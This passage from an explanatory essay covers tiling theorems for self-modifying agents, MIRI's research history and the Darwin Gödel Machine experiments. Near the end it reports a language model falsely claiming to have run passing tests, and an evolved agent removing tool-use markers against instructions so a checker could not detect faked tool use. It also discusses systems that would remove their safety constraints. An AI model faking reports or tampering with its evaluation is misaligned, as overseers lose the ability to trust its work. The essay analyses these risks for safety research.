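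One reader suggested a compromise: the agent would be updateless about what it observes but update on everything it computes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in a mugging that depends on a digit of π, but the reader expected such cases to be rare. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between learning by observation and learning by calculation. He also pointed out that other agents may not accept the compromise and may try to gain by committing before they think.

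The compromise also fails as a reflective decision theory, at least in those rare cases. The reader accepted that an agent that foresaw a mugging based on a digit could bind itself beforehand, for instance by building another agent that would pay. The agent's rule would then lead it to replace that rule, much as causal decision theory (CDT) does in Newcomb's problem.

### Work since *Understanding Trust*

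Theorem 3 treats edits as a separate class of actions with known and certain effects. In a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski drops this distinction and lets the agent assign any action some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. This is closer to how a real machine operates, since it might damage itself by accident or attempt an edit that fails. Demski (2026) calls the result an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

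In February 2026 Demski was still looking for an achievable next theorem. His *Coherent Care* (2026) proposes a definition of a decision problem that guarantees one kind of fairness. The problem can depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs in any number of situations, but not on the procedure's source code. Demski also wants the beliefs given to the agent to match what happens, because he thinks it unfair to misinform an agent and then blame it for choosing badly.

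For any single problem of this kind, UDT selects a procedure that does best on average. But no single procedure does best on all of them, because a UDT agent needs a prior and the problem doesn't supply one. Evidential decision theory (EDT) needs only the agent's present beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. Demski calls UDT's need for a prior a real drawback, and he thinks one of the main philosophical questions for its supporters is which mathematical truths the prior should include. He suggests that the agent might keep a prior alongside its current beliefs, so that the prior could change as the agent learned to think in new terms.

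Abram Demski now works on when one learner with limited computing power should come to trust another, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a research mentoring programme. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026), an apparently unreviewed document, tries to answer this question for Theorem 3. It allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by ε and shows that this error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so an edit can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. In the heating example, the controller that expected a 20% chance of choosing low had an error of 0.8, which is exactly how much better the edit looked.

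The document also tries to show that the error shrinks as the agent learns. It uses a framework from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which drops the usual assumption that an agent can perform every relevant computation. In this framework, competing hypotheses recommend actions and predict their rewards. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to test it, and may dismiss it only if the rewards fall short of the prediction. If the agent faces the same pair of choices repeatedly, its average error tends towards zero.

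This result depends on some strong conditions, one of which is that the agent's response to one observation tells it nothing about its response to the other. In the document's example, the first action is worth 0.9 if the later response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better whatever the later response is. But if the agent expects to follow the first action with the bad response and the second with the good one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and chooses the second. The same kind of correlation makes an EDT agent leave the extra $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. The document proposes avoiding the condition by settling for a weaker kind of optimality or by making the agent explore.

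Another condition is that the truly best response to the first observation isn't an edit, which is very close to what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove. The document keeps this condition when it switches to a weaker kind of optimality. The guarantee also covers only the average over many rounds, so the agent may still prefer an edit in some of them. If it makes a permanent edit in one of those rounds, the theorem may not apply to the resulting agent.

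## Whether the theory is needed in advance (2014 to 2026)

MIRI argued in 2014 that the theory should come before capable machines. Its critics answered that such machines could work out the theory themselves, or that it was the wrong theory for machines that learn. Demski's theorems describe agents that nobody could build, and existing programs already rewrite themselves without any such theorem.

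### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

One of MIRI's examples was an evolutionary search program, described by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, that was meant to make an oscillator. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence that a highly capable system will behave well elsewhere, because such a system may find strategies that its designers never imagined and so never tested.

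They think self-modification raises the stakes because, if people build a system that creates a much more capable one, the result depends on how well the first system reasoned about the change. Existing methods might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An AI general commanding a whole war would be much harder to verify, because it would have to devise plans that nobody had listed.

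Soares and Fallenstein therefore want to know what problem a system is meant to solve, and why it should be expected to solve it. The second question has to wait until there is a design to examine, but they think researchers can already work on the first. Like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they illustrate this with chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves. Without the idea of tree search, it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut should work.

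They admit that applications have often come before theory, and that their own work might prove irrelevant. But they worry that a poor theory could be good enough to build a dangerous machine. Causal reasoning, for example, might be enough to support a system smarter than people, even though it could lead that system to make systematically bad decisions.

### Leaving the problem to the machines

Soares and Fallenstein thought early AI systems could do much of the later research, provided people could trust the results. But they argued that no problem can safely be delegated to a highly intelligent agent that has a reason to deceive its programmers. They also thought it risky to delegate a task before understanding what the task is. For example, someone who didn't know probability theory couldn't ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning. That person could only ask for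 good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim, and would find it hard to tell whether the machine had answered the right question.

Christiano thought that the problem of trust between an AI and its successor was a good one to delegate to the AI. An AI that can design a better AI must understand a lot about why such designs work, and its successor would probably resemble it and rely on the same insights. It would be surprising if the AI could tell that its successor would be effective but not whether it would pursue the right goals. If people had already built an AI that did what they wanted, it would be motivated to get this right, and it could ask them how they had done it.

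The main reply was that there might be a "competence gap", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI that specialised in mathematics and computer science might learn to improve itself before it was any good at judging the risks, and by then it might be changing too quickly for people to help. A defender of MIRI's research accepted that the case for early work depends on this gap. There would be no advantage in having started early if an AI had sound preferences and, without modifying itself, had become as clever as all the mathematicians who might have worked on the problem, and faster than them.

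The two sides also disagreed about how hard it would be to build that first AI. To delegate the research, people need an AI that is powerful enough to do it and that they know is aligned with their goals. Christiano didn't think designing a powerful AI that does what its maker wants was much harder than designing any powerful AI.

Even a competent machine could design a flawed successor. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), for example, could design "son of CDT" without making any mistake by its own standards. Delegation therefore works only if the first machine has the right standard for judging successors or, as Christiano preferred, defers to people about what the standard should be.

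### Learning instead of proving

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that proof is the right tool. He compares a self-driving car with an imaginary AI that talks to everyone through a personal device and learns a detailed model of human society. Engineers designed most of the car's model of its surroundings, so they can specify that the car must let a cyclist pass before it turns right. People couldn't understand the AI's model, let alone design it, so they couldn't build in the same kind of detailed safeguards.

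Hibbard also thinks that people cannot adequately state their values as rules, and that an AI should learn them statistically instead. Because such a system would be difficult to prove ethical, he proposes estimating and minimizing the probability that it will fail.

He would define AI systems using only finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe, to avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets. With finitely many cases, a parent could in principle avoid the Löbian obstacle by checking every case its successor might meet, but doing so would violate the Vingean principle.

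Soares and Fallenstein had expected practical agents to reason with probabilities. They still studied proof, partly because engineers already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and partly because some of the same obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic logics. Demski has since moved some way towards Hibbard's view. He has lost interest in the Löbian approach because he thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and rely on solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than have it prove that each of its actions is safe.

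Hibbard's approach still needs some account of self-modification. Suppose designers estimate that a system has a 1% chance of failing. If the system rewrites itself, that estimate applies to the new version only if the designers accounted for the rewrite, and they may not be able to predict what the new version will do.

### Keeping part of the system fixed

A compromise is to let a system become very capable while part of it stays fixed. One reader of Demski's plans suggested fixing the top level of the learning algorithm. This might make it easier to argue that the system will keep certain desirable properties, because the part that produces them can't change.

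Demski was pessimistic about this for systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Training might produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement, even if the learning algorithm is fixed. A guarantee about how the system will behave once it has finished learning wouldn't help much, because any interesting system would take too long to reach that point. The reader replied that a good enough guarantee would cover the inner agents too, but doubted that people could work out how to train such a system within two decades.

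Demski thinks tiling matters even if designers never intend to let a system modify itself. If the system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, the designers are effectively in conflict with it and must make sure it never gets that chance.

### Reviewers, funding and MIRI's change of course

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had outside academics and its own technical advisers review a selection of MIRI's papers. It described the work as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the research had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work it might fund. The second conclusion was more tentative, because some of the advisers thought a version of the research could be valuable if done well. Open Philanthropy still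 gave MIRI $500,000. The following year it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of the work on logical induction.

The verdict on progress was about particular papers, and reviewers soon had a stronger result to judge in logical induction. Whether the work is useful is harder to settle, because that depends on whether the idealised problem resembles the one that will arise in real systems.

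MIRI moved away from this research in stages. In 2018, it announced that it was also pursuing new lines of work, most of which it would not publish, and in December 2020 it said that these had largely failed. In January 2024, it made policy and public communication its priorities, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. This reason is compatible with thinking that the theory is needed. MIRI's agent foundations team left later that year.

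Demski continued the work, and in late 2024 he advertised for people to spend ten hours a week on tiling theorems from January to April 2025. He wasn't being paid to run the project, asked for donations through Patreon, and was still looking for funding. He said he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. *Understanding Trust*, with its three theorems, came out in March 2025.

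### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programmers who want a program to improve itself have mostly relied on tests. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't mean that Claude approved the changes.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that edits its own code and tests the results. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have had to prove that each change was worthwhile, which they consider impossible in practice. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

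The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps 80 times.

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads records of tasks that the parent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set.
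5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent with score α, between 0 and 1, and n working children is chosen as a parent with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

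Agents can change their tools, their instructions and the way they organise their work, but not the language model, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the tests. The system therefore adopts the compromise of keeping one part fixed. No agent has to decide whether to trust a successor, because the fixed part determines this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They compared the system with versions that each lacked one of its features.

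| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to replace parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

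The fourth row shows how much self-improvement contributed. When a fixed agent modified the others, the gain on SWE-bench was 19 points instead of 30, so letting the modifying agents improve too added 11 points. Some of that difference might come from extra spending, since a full run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the fixed-agent version.

The improvements carried over to other language models unevenly. With a newer model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19.0%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best Polyglot agent two different models, it beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point each time.

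On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the agents that the system produced could still do basic code editing. Almost half of the changes would therefore have ended the process if the agent had applied them to its only copy. The system can tolerate these failures because every agent runs in a closed environment and the earlier versions remain in the archive. MIRI's argument was about changes that nobody could undo.

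### Systems that also change how they improve

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. An agent that programs well may not produce good descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search not by an agent's own score but by the performance of its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task rather than between rounds of testing.

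The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks will get better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the tasks are programming, since the agent modifies itself by programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry might be no better at editing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents in one program, one to do the tasks and one to make the changes, and lets the program edit both.

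The new system did about as well as the old one at programming. It also learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, with 71% accuracy. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0%, and a version adapted by hand scored 59%, though the difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored 0% only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

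Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of whether the system had learned how to improve by moving it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After earlier runs, they froze the part of the system that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to improve a grading agent that started at 0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 62%, but stayed at 0% with the original, untrained version of that part. The trained version had added a record of past scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that its latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected.

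This is evidence that a program can get better at improving programs, but it is weaker evidence that such gains build on one another. After 200 rounds on the grading task, agents that started with the earlier improvements reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

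### What passing a test shows

Testing a new agent on certain tasks can give good evidence of a large gain in programming skill, probably better than anyone could get by trying to prove that the change was useful. It gives much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a change causes an agent to delete important files in one task out of every thousand, the agent would get through a test of 200 tasks without deleting any about 82% of the time.

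An agent may also pass a test by interfering with it. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a language model from faking tool use. The model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to its records whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. After only two modifications in its line of descent, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The checker could then no longer detect faked tool use. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored lower, at 1.67 out of 2.

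The checker was fixed and hidden from the agents, but it relied on records produced by code they could change. A designer who wants to prevent a self-modifying system from tampering with its evaluation must therefore protect the records as well as the checker. Zhang and colleagues caught the problem by reading the changes, which becomes harder as the changes get more numerous and complicated.

Even an accurate test score is a weak predictor of later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a low score didn't mean that an agent's descendants would be poor. A high score doesn't guarantee good descendants either, because the new agent will write the next change and the test doesn't measure what kind of changes it will write. The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with this by testing every descendant in turn, which works as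 long as the tests remain adequate and a failed test does no lasting harm.

The remaining fixed parts may later become modifiable. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues have let their system modify its rule for choosing parents, and they suggest that later versions could modify the evaluation too. They acknowledge that keeping these parts fixed makes the system safer. A system that could edit its own evaluation could judge the new evaluation only by the old one.
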